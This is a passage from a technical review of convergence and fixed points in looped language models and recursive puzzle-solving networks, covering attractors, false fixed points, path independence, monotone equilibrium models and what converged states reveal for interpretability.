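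Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, counted a token as settled if its late steps were less than a quarter the size of its early ones. By that test, 98 to 100% of tokens settled in Huginn, Parcae and a retrofitted OLMo model, compared with 10 to 19% in Ouro-1.4B, which fits the results of Blayney and colleagues. In Ouro-2.6B, 93 to 96% settled. But they ran Ouro for only six iterations, and a state can slow down that much in six iterations while still drifting, so the larger Ouro may have no fixed point either.

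Tokens in the same text converge at different times. *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* (2026) measured this in a model of about 135 million parameters, trained with eight iterations on average. The median token converged by the sixth iteration, while about 10% of tokens were still changing at the eighth. Whitespace converged first and content words last. In *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026), Huang, Shi and colleagues found similar variation in Huginn, where a later token can converge before an earlier one. Model size may also affect how quickly tokens converge. In *BeNice! Closing Looping's Inference-Memory Gap via KV-Sharing* (2026), the largest of four Parcae models, with 1.3 billion parameters, converged more slowly than the other three. Problem difficulty seems to have little effect. In Olszowiec and colleagues' tests, the share of settled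 tokens changed by less than three percentage points between the easiest and hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems.

### Each layer has its own fixed point

A shared block usually contains several layers, and each changes the state. Suppose a block has two layers, the first computing 0.5z + 3 and the second 0.5z. If the state enters the block as 2, the first layer changes it to 4 and the second changes it back to 2. The whole block therefore has a fixed point at 2, even though the state is 4 between the layers on every pass. Neither 2 nor 4 is a fixed point of either layer alone, since the first layer's fixed point is 6 and the second's is 0.

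Blayney and colleagues prove that this holds for any number of layers. With three layers, for example, a fixed point z satisfies B₃(B₂(B₁(z))) = z. Applying B₁ to both sides shows that y = B₁(z) satisfies B₁(B₃(B₂(y))) = y, so y is a fixed point of the same loop started at the second layer. The same step gives a fixed point after B₂. A converged model therefore moves through the same sequence of states in every iteration. In a two-dimensional projection of the retrofitted Llama's states, the later iterations lie on top of one another.

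After convergence, a layer receives the same state every time it runs, so one description covers all later executions. This removes part of the problem that virtual layers pose for interpretability.

Attention patterns must then stabilise as well. A layer computes its pattern (how much each token draws on each earlier one) from its input X using fixed weights. If P is the pattern and t the iteration, Blayney and colleagues' bound comes to

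‖Pₜ − Pₜ₋₁‖ ≤ (Bκ/√d) ‖Xₜ − Xₜ₋₁‖,

where B is an upper limit on the size of the input, κ is the size of the product of the two weight matrices that compare tokens, and d is the width of the attention component. When the input stops changing, the right-hand side goes to zero and the pattern stops changing too.

Stable attention over a few iterations is weak evidence of a fixed point. Over the first eight iterations, each layer's attention pattern in all four models was most similar to that layer's own pattern in other iterations. This was true even of Ouro, whose layers changed their behaviour only later.

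Pappone, Crisostomi and Rodolà (2025), in *Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers*, studied a different arrangement, a 12-layer model the size of GPT-2 with separate loops for layer 4, layers 5 and 6 together, and layer 7. Within a loop, the steps shrank quickly, usually over 5 to 10 iterations. The state moved much further between loops than in an average step inside one. Blayney and colleagues' cycles fit the same pattern, in which the state moves much further when different weights act on it in turn than when the same weights act again.

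Pappone and colleagues also measured the angle between successive steps. In later checkpoints its cosine was about 0.5 to 0.65, so the state turned by roughly 50 to 60 degrees at each step and traced a spiral. A stopping rule based only on step size can end such a run too early, since a state can circle in small steps without settling. They instead stopped iterating when the difference between two successive steps stayed small for two iterations in a row, which reduced running time without a noticeable loss of quality. They studied only one small model and averaged their measurements over tokens, which could hide tokens that behave differently.

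### Orbits and steady drifts

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), who trained Huginn, report in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* that the state at some tokens does not reach a fixed point. In a question that begins "Claire makes a 3 egg omelette", the state at "3" kept circling in an orbit. They often saw orbits at words such as "makes" and "thinks", which shape the structure of the answer. At the word "wrong" in an unsafe request, the state drifted steadily in one direction, a pattern they call a slider. The same patterns appeared from different random starting states.

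Geiping and colleagues suggested that orbits might help with arithmetic, as periodic patterns do in some ordinary transformers, and that sliders might count iterations. Both ideas come from looking at trajectories, and nobody has yet shown that Huginn's answers depend on either pattern. However, the patterns appear on words that matter to the answer, which is a reason not to dismiss them as noise.

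Exceptions to convergence are rare, at least in their large forms. Blayney and colleagues classified every token in the GSM8K test set and found that only 0.02% of Huginn's tokens did not converge. With the long system prompt (standing instructions placed before the question) Geiping and colleagues used for their plots, the figure was 0.14%, and 2.8% of questions contained at least one such token. Replacing that prompt with the same number of padding tokens gave 0.05%, so its length alone doesn't explain the increase. The retrofitted Llama had almost no such tokens.

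These figures depend on a generous definition of convergence. A token counted as converged if its state had a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with the final state in 90% of iterations. A state can keep circling at up to about 18 degrees from its final direction and still pass, so small orbits could be much more common. Blayney and colleagues chose the thresholds by eye and advise caution about the exact percentages. They also found that, on the question that produced Huginn's largest orbit, how widely each layer spread its attention barely changed between iterations. An orbit may therefore affect how to interpret the state at one token without changing a layer's general role.

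### What makes a model converge

Ouro differs from the other three models in that it has no input injection, uses a different normalisation, and always ran four iterations in training. To separate the effects of architecture from those of training, Blayney and colleagues built 12-layer models with random weights, using each model family's normalisation with and without injection, and averaged the results over five random initialisations. None of the designs was stable without injection. Adding it made most of them stable, but the design with Ouro's normalisation remained unstable.

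In one of the designs without injection, the state grew without limit. Each iteration's contribution eventually became too small by comparison to change the state's direction, so the design seemed to converge when measured by cosine similarity, which compares only directions.

Injection also determines whether a fixed point is useful. In *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers*, Labovich (2026) proves under mild assumptions that, for almost all weights, a looped network without injection has only isolated fixed points. These fixed points are the same for every input, and the input affects which one the network reaches only by determining the basin in which the state starts. With injection, the fixed point can move smoothly as the input changes, at the rate dz*/dx from the previous section.

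The linear part of the update partly explains why injection stabilises a model. Parcae's update is hₜ₊₁ = A hₜ + B e + R(hₜ, e), where R is the contribution of the transformer layers. If R is ignored, each iteration multiplies a deviation by A, and deviations shrink to zero only if the spectral radius of A is below 1. Without injection, A is the identity matrix, because the layers only add to the state. Its spectral radius is 1, so deviations neither grow nor shrink. Models that inject the input through a learned matrix replace the identity with part of that matrix. Blayney and colleagues show that, in very wide models, the usual random initial values give this part a spectral radius below 1.

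Training did not undo this in the models they measured. The spectral radius of A was 0.48, 0.45 and 0.52 in the retrofitted versions of Llama, TinyLlama and OLMo-2, and 0.24 in Huginn. These measurements are consistent with convergence but do not prove it, because the full Jacobian of an iteration also includes the derivative of R. For example, in a system with one variable and A = 0.5, an R with a slope of 0.7 gives a total slope of 1.2, so deviations grow.

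The linear analysis does not strictly hold for Huginn, because it normalises the state inside every layer, which rescales the whole sum by an amount that depends on the state. The update therefore can't be split into a fixed matrix A and a remainder, and 0.24 is not the fraction of a deviation that survives.

Blayney and colleagues therefore tested the condition by training versions of the 140-million-parameter Parcae in which they replaced A with a single number ρ to set the spectral radius of the linear part to 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1.0. The number of iterations in training averaged 8 and never exceeded 16. They then ran the models for up to 128 iterations. At ρ = 1.0 the state kept growing, and perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) rose beyond the iteration counts used in training. At lower values, both the state and perplexity stayed steady. Since little else differed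 between the models, this is the best evidence that the carry-over of the state controls stability, though it comes from one small architecture.

Injection alone does not ensure that a model tolerates extra iterations. Huang and colleagues trained models of Huginn's design, which includes injection, always with five iterations. Running the models for 64 iterations raised perplexity by more than 25% when they had computed gradients through all five training iterations, but by at most 2% when they had computed gradients through only the last two. One plausible reason is that computing gradients through all five lets the model learn a sequence of exactly five steps, while computing them through only the last two trains those steps to improve whatever state they receive. Varying the number of iterations during training also produced models that tolerate extra ones.

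Huang and colleagues used a second test of convergence, which checks whether the remaining differences between iterations affect the answer instead of measuring distances between states. Attention reads stored vectors for earlier tokens, and a looped model normally stores a separate set for each iteration. If the states have converged, replacing the other sets with the last one should barely change the answer. Earlier work had found that this replacement barely affects Huginn's GSM8K accuracy but makes Ouro's collapse. In Huang and colleagues' own 1.6-billion-parameter model with fixed depth and full gradients, accuracy fell from 50.6% to 21.2%.

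The effect of normalising the state is less clear. In Labovich's small transformers for sudoku, normalisation after each iteration reduced the spectral radius of the full loop, and all the converged states had a radius below 1. Yang and colleagues trained one-layer models on four-digit addition and found that normalising the running state kept it bounded but led it to attractors that gave poor answers. Their update map, though, takes only the current state, with no injection of the input. Labovich's result suggests that normalising without injection would fail because a network that settles strongly without injection tends to lose the input.

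Yang and colleagues also found that models that did not normalise the running state could stay accurate far beyond the trained depth if the number of iterations had varied in training, even though their states kept drifting. Accuracy after many iterations therefore does not prove that a model has reached a fixed point.

### Models built to converge

In May 2026 two groups published methods designed to reach a fixed point. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Solve the Loop*, cite Blayney and colleagues' finding as motivation for their Attractor Models. An ordinary transformer, the backbone, first produces an initial output state y₀. A second, usually smaller network f then refines y₀ to a fixed point y* = f(y*, y₀). As in a deep equilibrium model, a root-finding algorithm solves for y*. The algorithm, Anderson acceleration, combines several past guesses to reach the solution in fewer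 steps. Training uses the one-step gradient.

At 770 million parameters, the Attractor Model reached a perplexity of 12.09, compared with 12.49 for Parcae and 13.08 for an ordinary transformer. In smaller versions, convergence depended strongly on injection, which means adding the proposal to the state at every step. With injection, 99.7% of tokens converged within the step limit, compared with 12.4% when the proposal served only as the starting state.

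The search added little once the models were trained. Their quality peaked after one step, and the backbone's initial proposal was already close to the converged result. With no search steps, the 140-million-parameter version matched or beat a Parcae model of the same size running eight iterations. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad use the term equilibrium internalization for the way the backbone learns during training to start near the fixed point. This is convenient for interpretability because most of the computation then happens in a one-pass transformer with distinct layers. But studying the path to the fixed point would reveal little about how these language models arrive at an answer. The researchers' puzzle-solving models have no such backbone, so this conclusion may not apply to them.

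Yang and colleagues instead fine-tuned an existing model, Ouro-1.4B, with a varying number of iterations and a penalty on an estimate of the Jacobian's spectral radius. Across five mathematics benchmarks, the model averaged 74.18% at four iterations and 65.55% at eight. With ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, the scores were 70.46% and 52.97%. The penalty slowed the decline but did not stop it, so the model probably still lacks a good fixed point on these tasks. On four-digit addition, a small model trained from scratch by this method converged and stayed at 100% accuracy however long it ran.

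### Each iteration repeats the stages of an ordinary transformer

If a converged layer does the same thing at every iteration, researchers can check whether that behavior is already known from ordinary transformers. Earlier work divides those models into rough stages. Some layers, often early ones, mix information between tokens. Middle layers build a representation especially useful for classifying the text, and late layers refine the next-token prediction.

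Blayney and colleagues measured the first stage with a mixing score, which is based on how evenly each token's attention is spread. For the i-th token in a text, they took the entropy of its attention over the i tokens it can attend to and divided it by log i, the largest possible value. They then averaged the results over all tokens except the first. The score is 0 if every token attends to a single token and 1 if attention is perfectly even.

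The scores rose and fell across the layers in the same way in every iteration, and for most models this pattern resembled the one across an ordinary transformer's full depth. The correlation with a comparable one-pass model was 0.89 for the retrofitted Llama, 0.81 for Parcae and 0.47 for Ouro. Probes and lenses showed a similar progression. Within an iteration, probes decoded answers best from the middle layers, and next-token predictions generally became more accurate towards the end. The mixing results also held on HellaSwag, a test of everyday knowledge without mathematics.

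The two highest correlations should be discounted somewhat, because part of the agreement comes from the layers before and after the loop, which run only once. These layers make up 8 of the 14 in the retrofitted Llama and 12 of the 18 in Parcae. The retrofitted Llama also inherited its layers from the model it was compared with. Ouro's lower correlation is in some ways more informative, because all its layers are in the loop and were trained from scratch.

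Small models that Blayney and colleagues trained themselves suggest that the stages arise without special encouragement. These models always ran four iterations, and the stages appeared even though training counted only the final output and so did not reward a complete sequence of stages within each iteration. The stages matched those of an ordinary transformer most closely in models without input injection. Injection improved the match in the last iteration but worsened it in the earlier ones. Input injection, which helps a model converge, may therefore make its early iterations less like an ordinary transformer.

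Huginn is the exception, with a correlation of −0.24. Blayney and colleagues attribute this to its normalisation. In ordinary transformers, a few numbers in the state grow far larger than the rest. These massive activations concentrate attention on particular tokens, often the first, which produces the changes in mixing. Huginn rescales the state so often that they can't form. When the researchers removed massive activations from the retrofitted Llama by setting the output of one component in its second layer to zero, its stages no longer resembled those of the original Llama. This shows that the stages depend on massive activations in a model that has them, but showing that normalisation prevents the stages in Huginn would require training a Huginn without it.

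### How far knowledge of ordinary transformers carries over

Whether a model converges is separate from whether it resembles an ordinary transformer. Huginn converges but lacks the stages familiar from ordinary transformers, while Ouro has recognisable stages in the iterations it was trained for but doesn't converge. If a model reaches a fixed point, a description of one of its layers will remain valid at later iterations, but that description may not match anything known from other models.

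In the Parcae variants, the mixing curve at ρ = 0.25 stayed close to its trained form through all 128 iterations, but at ρ = 1.0 it drifted. Ouro's curve also drifted at depths beyond those used in training. Someone who had worked out the roles of the layers in a stable model could reuse the results at any later depth. They would have to check the results again if the model were unstable.

The knowledge that carries over is still coarse. Two layers can have the same mixing score while attending to different tokens for different reasons, so matching curves do not show that the models share circuits or features. Retrofitted models are the most promising case, because their layers started out in an ordinary transformer that researchers can study alongside them. Even in these models, an attention component may not keep its old function after further training in a loop. Convergence may also make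 a model harder to interpret, if researchers can no longer tell from the final state how the model reached it.

The largest looped models stop after two to four iterations, while the median token in the 135-million-parameter model needed about six to converge. Ouro, which runs for four iterations and does not reach a fixed point, is therefore probably a better guide to the largest models than Huginn after 128 iterations. Ouro's attention patterns stay similar across its four iterations, but its compression of information, as measured by the entropy of the state, changes from one iteration to the next and does not follow the pattern in Llama. For such models, the known stages are a reasonable first guess about what a layer does, but one would need to test that guess separately at each iteration.

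## When one input has several stable answers

When a settling network's update map has several attractors for one input, as the tanh map does, its answer depends on where the run starts as well as on the weights and the input. The answer can also depend on the solver. Starting from 0, plain iteration of the tanh map converges to 0.978, but Newton's method, a common root-finding algorithm, converges to the unstable fixed point near −0.31. Deep equilibrium models also use root-finding algorithms, so they can return a fixed point that plain iteration would not reach.

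To explain why a network settled on a particular answer, a researcher has to know which other attractors the same input allows and what led the run to this one. Most of the evidence comes from small networks that solve puzzles such as Sudoku, because a proper Sudoku has exactly one solution and a program can check every answer.

### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model and its fixed-point assumption

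Guan Wang and colleagues published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model in 2025. In *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, Ren and Liu (2026) studied how the model solves Sudokus and where it fails.

The model has two four-layer transformer modules, each with its own part of the state. The low-level module updates its part at every step, and the high-level module updates the other part after every second step. Four low-level steps make up a segment. The high-level part carries over to the next segment, while the low-level part resets to a learned starting value. A run lasts up to 16 segments, and a small halting component determines after each one whether to stop. Ren and Liu treat each segment as one iteration of a single update map, z ← F(z, x).

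The input has one token for each of the 81 cells, either a digit or a blank. The model outputs a digit for every cell, including those already filled in. Nothing in the architecture forces the model to copy the given digits.

Training computes a loss after every segment and uses the one-step gradient, which covers only that segment and leaves out the factor (I − J)⁻¹. Wang and colleagues justified this gradient by assuming that the state stops changing once the answer is correct, which makes the solution a fixed point, and that J is close to zero there. Ren and Liu tested whether the state stops changing.

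The model seemed stable on Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of very hard puzzles. Whenever it solved a test puzzle, later segments left the solution unchanged. Ren and Liu then gave it nearly finished puzzles, made by blanking one row or one cell of a complete grid, and it stayed stable on only about 75% of them. In some runs it found the solution within two segments and then changed correct digits to wrong ones. In rarer cases it never produced a correct grid, even though only one cell was blank.

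Their explanation is that every segment learns to go from a very hard puzzle to its solution in one step, so training rarely includes the nearly finished grids that would teach the model to keep a good answer unchanged. They tested this by adding an easier copy of each training puzzle, with some blanks filled in. The failures on easy puzzles disappeared, and accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme rose from 55.0% to 59.9%. So the architecture can keep a solution unchanged, but the original training taught it to do so only on puzzles like those in the training set. Checking for fixed points only on the benchmark would have missed the problem.

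### False fixed points

Ren and Liu projected the states of each run onto their first two principal components and sorted the runs on hard puzzles into four kinds.

| Kind of run | What the state does | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial success | reaches the solution in the first few segments | correct |
| Non-trivial success | lingers near one point for many segments, then jumps to the solution | correct |
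| Trivial failure | wanders or oscillates | wrong |
| Non-trivial failure | converges to a fixed point | wrong |

For one puzzle of the non-trivial success kind, they started the model from many points on the two-component plane. From points closer to the correct fixed point, the model reached it in one or two segments. From points closer to a false fixed point, the model stayed near that one for a long and variable time, sometimes for the whole run. A clear boundary separated the two groups of starting points.

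To find out what makes the false point attractive, they counted the conflicts in the decoded grid:

E = Σᵤ Σ_d max(0, n(d, u) − 1),

where u runs over the 27 rows, columns and boxes, d over the nine digits, and n(d, u) is the number of times d appears in u. A row with two 5s adds 1. On the straight line from the false fixed point to the correct one, E first rises slightly and then falls to zero, so the false point lies in a shallow minimum. A process that only ever reduced conflicts would stop there. Ren and Liu add that it would be premature to say the model carries out an optimisation of this quantity.

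That caution is warranted because the picture comes from one puzzle and one plane through a space of more than 41,000 dimensions (81 cells with 512 numbers each). A minimum on a plane need not be a minimum in the whole space. For example, x² + y² − w² has a minimum at the origin on the plane w = 0 but falls in both directions along w. The count also ignores the given digits, so a legal grid that contradicts them still scores zero.

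Some of these points may also not be attractors. The model is deterministic, so a run that enters an attractor's basin cannot leave it. If a run stays near a false point for a while and then reaches the solution, that point was a saddle or a slow region for that run. Only the non-trivial failures could involve real attractors at false points, and even those runs might have escaped if they had continued longer.

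### What raised accuracy from 55.0% to 96.9%

Besides the easier training puzzles, Ren and Liu gave the model more attempts in two ways. First, they relabeled the digits, for example by exchanging all 3s and 7s, to make nine equivalent versions of a puzzle whose solutions are easy to translate back. Second, they ran ten checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved about 1,000 steps apart in the second half of training. They counted attempts that the halting component did not stop within the limit as failures, and chose the answer by majority vote among the rest.

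| Attempts | Accuracy with original training | Accuracy with easier puzzles added |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 55.0% | 59.9% |
| Ten checkpoints | 64.2% | 79.3% |
| Relabelled puzzles | 73.2% | 78.4% |
| Both | 85.4% | 96.9% |

Separately, the three changes add 4.9, 9.2 and 18.2 percentage points, a total of 32.3, but together they add 41.9. Using ten checkpoints adds 19.4 points with the easier training puzzles and 9.2 without them. One plausible reason is that a model that stays at a correct solution once it reaches one contributes more correct answers to the vote.

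On Maze-Hard, by contrast, false fixed points were rare, and most failures came from unstable answers. The task is to find the best path through a 30 × 30 grid. Accuracy rose from 74.5% to 93.3%, and the checkpoints alone raised it to 92.1%.

### Guessing, searching or refining

Ren and Liu conclude that the model guesses rather than reasons. On a single puzzle, the loss stays flat for many segments and then drops to zero. The drop comes at different times for different puzzles, so the loss averaged over all test puzzles falls smoothly. Ren and Liu argue convincingly that this smooth average is not evidence that the model refines its answer gradually.

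It is harder to tell guessing from searching, because both can produce a flat error curve followed by a drop. An ordinary program that solves Sudokus by trying digits and backtracking produces faulty grids for a long time and then finishes quickly, since each correct digit narrows down the rest.

Further evidence comes from a close relative of the model, the Tiny Recursive Model, introduced in *Less is More* (2025). It replaces the two modules and their 27 million parameters with a single two-layer network of 7 million. In *When Recursive Models Finish Computing*, Krishna, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran two versions of it on 1,000 hard Sudokus for 512 steps instead of the usual 16. One version uses attention, and the other uses a simpler way of mixing information between cells.

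In the attention version, the hidden state shows the same jump on puzzles solved after step 16. The part of the state that holds the current answer typically changed by 24% of its size in the step before the solution and by 88% in the step that produced it. For 99.3% of these puzzles, the change in the solving step was the largest up to that point. The jump is therefore not just an effect of decoding the state into digits.

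The late solutions are spread over time somewhat as they would be if the network were guessing. Half came within 46 steps after step 16. If every further step had the same chance of success, a quarter would have come within 19 steps and three quarters within 92. The actual figures were 17 and 114. But a systematic search that takes longer on some puzzles than on others could produce the same spread.

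The benefit of extra attempts is weaker evidence of guessing than it appears. A relabelled puzzle is a different input and a later checkpoint has different weights, so the attempts use different update maps and are not repeated guesses with the same one. To tell guessing from searching, we would need to know whether, during the flat stretch of the error curve, the state holds information about what the model has already ruled out, and error curves cannot show that.

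### Stuck, moving or unfinished

Many apparent failures are runs that stopped too soon. In the experiments of Krishna and colleagues, the attention version solved 59.2% of the puzzles by step 16 and 87.5% by step 512. The other version went from 74.4% to 91.9%. In both, more than two thirds of the puzzles unsolved at step 16 were solved by step 512. Of the 875 puzzles the attention version solved, 859 never lost their solution, and the other 16 lost it but recovered it. On most of the puzzles that stayed unsolved, the network's state was still changing substantially, so it had not settled at a false fixed point.

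Even the solved states are stable only in a limited sense. At step 512 of the attention version, a small deviation along the run's direction of travel typically shrank to about 0.3 of its size in one step, but one in the most sensitive direction grew about 27-fold. After 16 steps, such deviations had fallen to about a tenth of their original size in the attention version but were still 1.9 times that size in the other version, so the runs of that other version are not evidence that the solution attracts nearby states from every direction.

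In *Fractal basins trap latent reasoning*, Lai, Bao and colleagues (2026) argue that nearly correct answers are usually saddles. They varied the starting state over a random two-dimensional slice and counted the iterations until the decoded answer stopped changing. On hard problems, neighbouring starting states took very different numbers of iterations, and the pattern stayed intricate under magnification. They found this in several models, on Sudokus, mazes, arithmetic problems and visual puzzles. The slower runs passed close to saddles, where the decoded grids had repeated digits or the maze paths ran into dead ends.

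They also followed a small looped transformer through its training on systems of eight equations in eight unknowns, where each unknown can be 0, 1 or 2. Early in training, the model had many stable fixed points, most of them at wrong solutions. After about 150,000 training steps, the wrong ones lost their stability and became saddles, and runs began to reach the correct solution. Nearby runs separated only along directions belonging to unknowns that take several steps of elimination to find. This fits a search through candidate answers better than blind guessing.

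However, these statistics cannot be used to estimate how common false attractors are, because Lai and colleagues left out every slice in which fewer than 90% of the starts reached the model's final answer. Those are the slices where competing attractors would show up.

Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners*, found states that look like false attractors in the Tiny Recursive Model. At one of them, an iteration changed the state by only 0.00002% of its size, yet the decoded grid was wrong. Some of these states had an estimated spectral radius below 1, so small deviations should eventually die out. But such states probably account for only a minority of the early failures. On Sudoku-Extreme, running the model for 6,400 steps, with a program checking every answer along the way, raised accuracy from 86.0% to 98.2%, so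 running longer was enough to fix about seven in eight of the original errors.

When Shi and colleagues added noise to failed states, none of the runs recovered at any noise level they tried. Adding noise to the starting state rescued many runs, but the effect dropped sharply after only two steps. Disturbances chosen using the known solution freed some failed runs, so ways out exist, but a random direction in such a large space almost never matches one.

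Changing the input works better because it changes the update map. Shi and colleagues write a tentative digit into a blank cell and restart from the usual starting state. In the example above, this raised the change per iteration from 0.00002% to 22.5%, so the false answer was no longer close to a fixed point. They also proved, for small 4 × 4 Sudoku models, that gradually changing the encoded input can make a false attractor merge with an unstable fixed point, after which both vanish. The tanh map loses its lower attractor in the same way.

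A search over tentative digits and equivalent versions of the puzzle reached 99.7% on Sudoku-Extreme without a program to check the answers. After the input is altered, the network often needs to restart from its usual initial state. With some altered inputs, runs that continued from the failed state stayed wrong, while runs from the usual start succeeded. The failed state had evidently moved into another basin of attraction, which still existed under the new input.

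### Making the result independent of the start

Another remedy is to train a network so that its starting state doesn't affect the outcome. In *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*, Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022) call a network path independent on an input if it ends in the same long-run behaviour, either a fixed point or a cycle, from every starting state.

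The asymptotic alignment score measures how similar a network's end states are when it processes the same input from two different starting states. The network first settles on each input from its usual start. It then settles on each input again, starting from the state it had reached for a different input. The score is the average cosine similarity between the two end states for the same input. A score of 1 means that the two end states point in the same direction for every input.

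Testing a few alternative starts might miss other attractors, so Anil and colleagues also used an optimiser to search for starts that lead to them. On 13 × 13 mazes, a network with a score of 0.32 was 87.12% accurate from the usual start and 0% accurate from the starts the optimiser found. For a network with a score of 1.00, the optimiser found no start that lowered accuracy from 100%. These results support the score as a measure of path independence, but they don't prove that the second network is path independent, since the search could have missed a harmful start.

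The score predicted which networks could use extra iterations to solve harder problems than those in training. In one task, networks trained on 32-bit strings had to report, at each position, whether the number of ones so far was odd, and many of the test strings were longer. In another, networks trained on 9 × 9 mazes had to solve larger ones. Networks with high scores improved when they ran longer, and networks with low scores got worse.

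Anil and colleagues retrained 12 of the networks for the bit task to test whether path independence caused the higher accuracy. Starting half of the examples from random states raised the score and the accuracy, as did varying the number of iterations. Penalising agreement between runs from different starts lowered both. These interventions are better evidence than the correlation, although each may also affect accuracy in other ways.

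The score is also useful for judging a single answer. In networks that performed well on the training task, answers that stayed the same from different starting points were much more likely to be correct, so disagreement can flag a doubtful answer even when the correct one is unknown. Agreement doesn't prove that an answer is correct, because a network with a single attractor at a wrong answer is also perfectly path independent.

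Huang, Geng and Kolter (2026), in *Equilibrium Reasoners*, applied the idea to a network like the Tiny Recursive Model, training it from random starting states and adding a little noise at every iteration. On mazes, their measure of dependence on the starting state fell from 28.6% to 1.3%, and accuracy rose from 44.9% to 82.2%. On Sudoku-Extreme, the measure fell from 3.6% to 0.1%, but accuracy rose only from 84.8% to 86.4%. Running the trained model longer and from 128 different starting states raised Sudoku accuracy to 99.8%.

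The training also changed how reliably convergence indicated a correct answer. In the original network, picking the run whose state was changing least could work worse than a majority vote, because some runs settled firmly on wrong answers. After the new training, picking the most settled run worked better than the vote. Anyone using a monitor that treats a settled state as a sign of a correct answer would therefore have to check that this holds for each model.

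The method does not transfer to every puzzle. When Shi and colleagues trained models on Tapa, a cell-shading puzzle, the Equilibrium Reasoner solved 26.7% even with a program that picked out any correct answer among its attempts. The standard Tiny Recursive Model solved 72.8%. Building convergence into the network does not ensure correct answers either. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad reported that their puzzle-solving Attractor Models scored 93.1% on Maze-Hard, but the models scored 53.6% when Shi and colleagues trained and tested them without a program to pick out correct answers.

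### Networks with exactly one fixed point

Some architectures rule out competing attractors by design. Sato and Iiduka (2026), in *Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models*, use a contraction, a map for which

‖f(z₁) − f(z₂)‖ ≤ r ‖z₁ − z₂‖

holds for all states z₁ and z₂, with r below 1. Two fixed points would have to stay as far apart after an iteration as before, but the map brings them closer together, so there can be only one.

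Monotone equilibrium models, which Ezra Winston and Zico Kolter introduced in 2020, guarantee a single fixed point under a weaker condition. The update is z ← σ(Wz + Ux + b), where σ is a function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The weights must satisfy

zᵀ(I − W)z ≥ m‖z‖²

for every z and some positive m. If z is a single number, this means that W is at most 1 − m. The update then rises less steeply than z itself, so the two can be equal at only one point. The tanh map has W = 2 and violates the condition.

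W can still be strongly negative, so the map need not be a contraction and plain iteration may not converge. With W = −3, the map z ← max(0, 1 − 3z) has its only fixed point at 0.25, but iterating from 0 alternates between 1 and 0 forever. Moving only a quarter of the way toward the new value at each step leads to 0.25. Monotone models therefore use solvers that take such partial steps and always converge.

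Having a single fixed point for each input makes it possible to prove statements about whole regions of inputs. *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks* (Müller, Fischer and colleagues, 2023) presents Craft, a tool for proving that a monotone model gives the same label to every slightly altered version of an image. Craft applies the update to a set of states large enough to cover all the altered images, and repeats this until the new set lies inside the previous one. For any of these images, a run that starts inside the previous set then stays there, and because the run converges to the only fixed point, the set must contain that point. Further updates shrink the set. If all the remaining states give the same label, the proof is complete.

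The usual method for programs with loops keeps every state the loop might pass through. This makes the set of states unnecessarily large, because the label depends only on the final state. Müller and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that has two inputs and a two-number state, and assigns class 1 if its output is positive. For the inputs 0.2 and 0.5, the output is about 0.038. If each input can vary by 0.05, the true outputs range from about 0.015 to 0.062, so the class never changes. Craft proves this, but the usual method cannot, because the range it produces includes zero.

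Craft also represents its sets in a form that does not grow with each iteration and allows a quick check of whether one set lies inside another. Müller and colleagues report that Craft was about 100 times faster than earlier tools for monotone models, handled models about ten times larger, and certified 25% higher accuracy. Craft's proofs cover untested inputs, but they do not show which features of the image led to the label.

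The guarantee need not limit what a network can represent. An update that ignores z and computes g(x) with an ordinary network is a contraction, and its fixed point is g(x). But then g has to compute the whole answer in one pass. If the network spreads the computation over many iterations, a contraction limits how much earlier iterations can contribute. With r = 0.5, a difference between two states shrinks to less than a thousandth of its original size after ten iterations. Anil and colleagues studied unrestricted architectures because they considered it unclear whether contractive ones lose expressiveness in practice.

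Constraining an image classifier seems to reduce its accuracy only slightly. Sato and Iiduka limited the size of a classifier's weights, weakened the connections that carry its state forward and simplified its normalisation. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, these changes made the classifier up to 4.75 times faster with a minor drop in accuracy.

A monotone network has only one fixed point. Saddles are also fixed points, so the network cannot have any besides its attractor. If Lai and colleagues are right that trained networks work through dead ends in hard puzzles by passing close to saddles, a monotone network would have to solve those puzzles in some other way.

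## What the converged state hides about the computation

The end state of a path-independent network does not reveal how a run got there. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, ask whether a looped transformer runs an algorithm one step per iteration. They argue that many measurements of the computation itself also fail to reveal how the network reached its end state. The obvious tests are to skip an iteration and see whether the answer gets worse, or to compare what the network does in successive iterations. Neither test can settle the question if the state has already stopped changing.

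### Why late measurements agree

Suppose a run of T iterations reaches a fixed point z* after s iterations, with at least k iterations left. Every later application of the update map returns z*, so skipping k of them gives the same final state and the same answer. The Jacobian depends only on the input and the state, so it is identical in every iteration after s. The readings of any feature dictionary are also identical, as is any causal diagram that researchers build from those features. This argument holds regardless of what happened before iteration s.

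Imagine two networks that determine whether a string of eight bits has an odd number of ones. One counts all the ones in its first iteration. The other processes one bit per iteration and finishes in iteration 8. If both then hold their answers until iteration 20, skipping iteration 15 doesn't change either network's answer, and within each network, iterations 15 and 16 look alike.

Real networks only come close to a fixed point. If each late iteration moves the state by at most ε and the map does not stretch differences between states, skipping k iterations changes the final state by at most kε. Hannagan's image classifier may not meet this condition, because its map can stretch a deviation before shrinking it. The Jacobian at z* can still be used to judge how stable the answer is and how sensitive it is to the input.

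### Sixty-four networks that looked alike

Zhang and colleagues trained 64 small looped transformers on the running odd-or-even count that Anil and colleagues also used and on adding one to a binary number. The networks differed in input injection, position encoding, number of iterations and random initial weights. All were perfect at the training lengths. On longer strings their accuracy ranged from 0 to 1, and from 0.10 to 0.95 even among networks that differed only in their initial weights.

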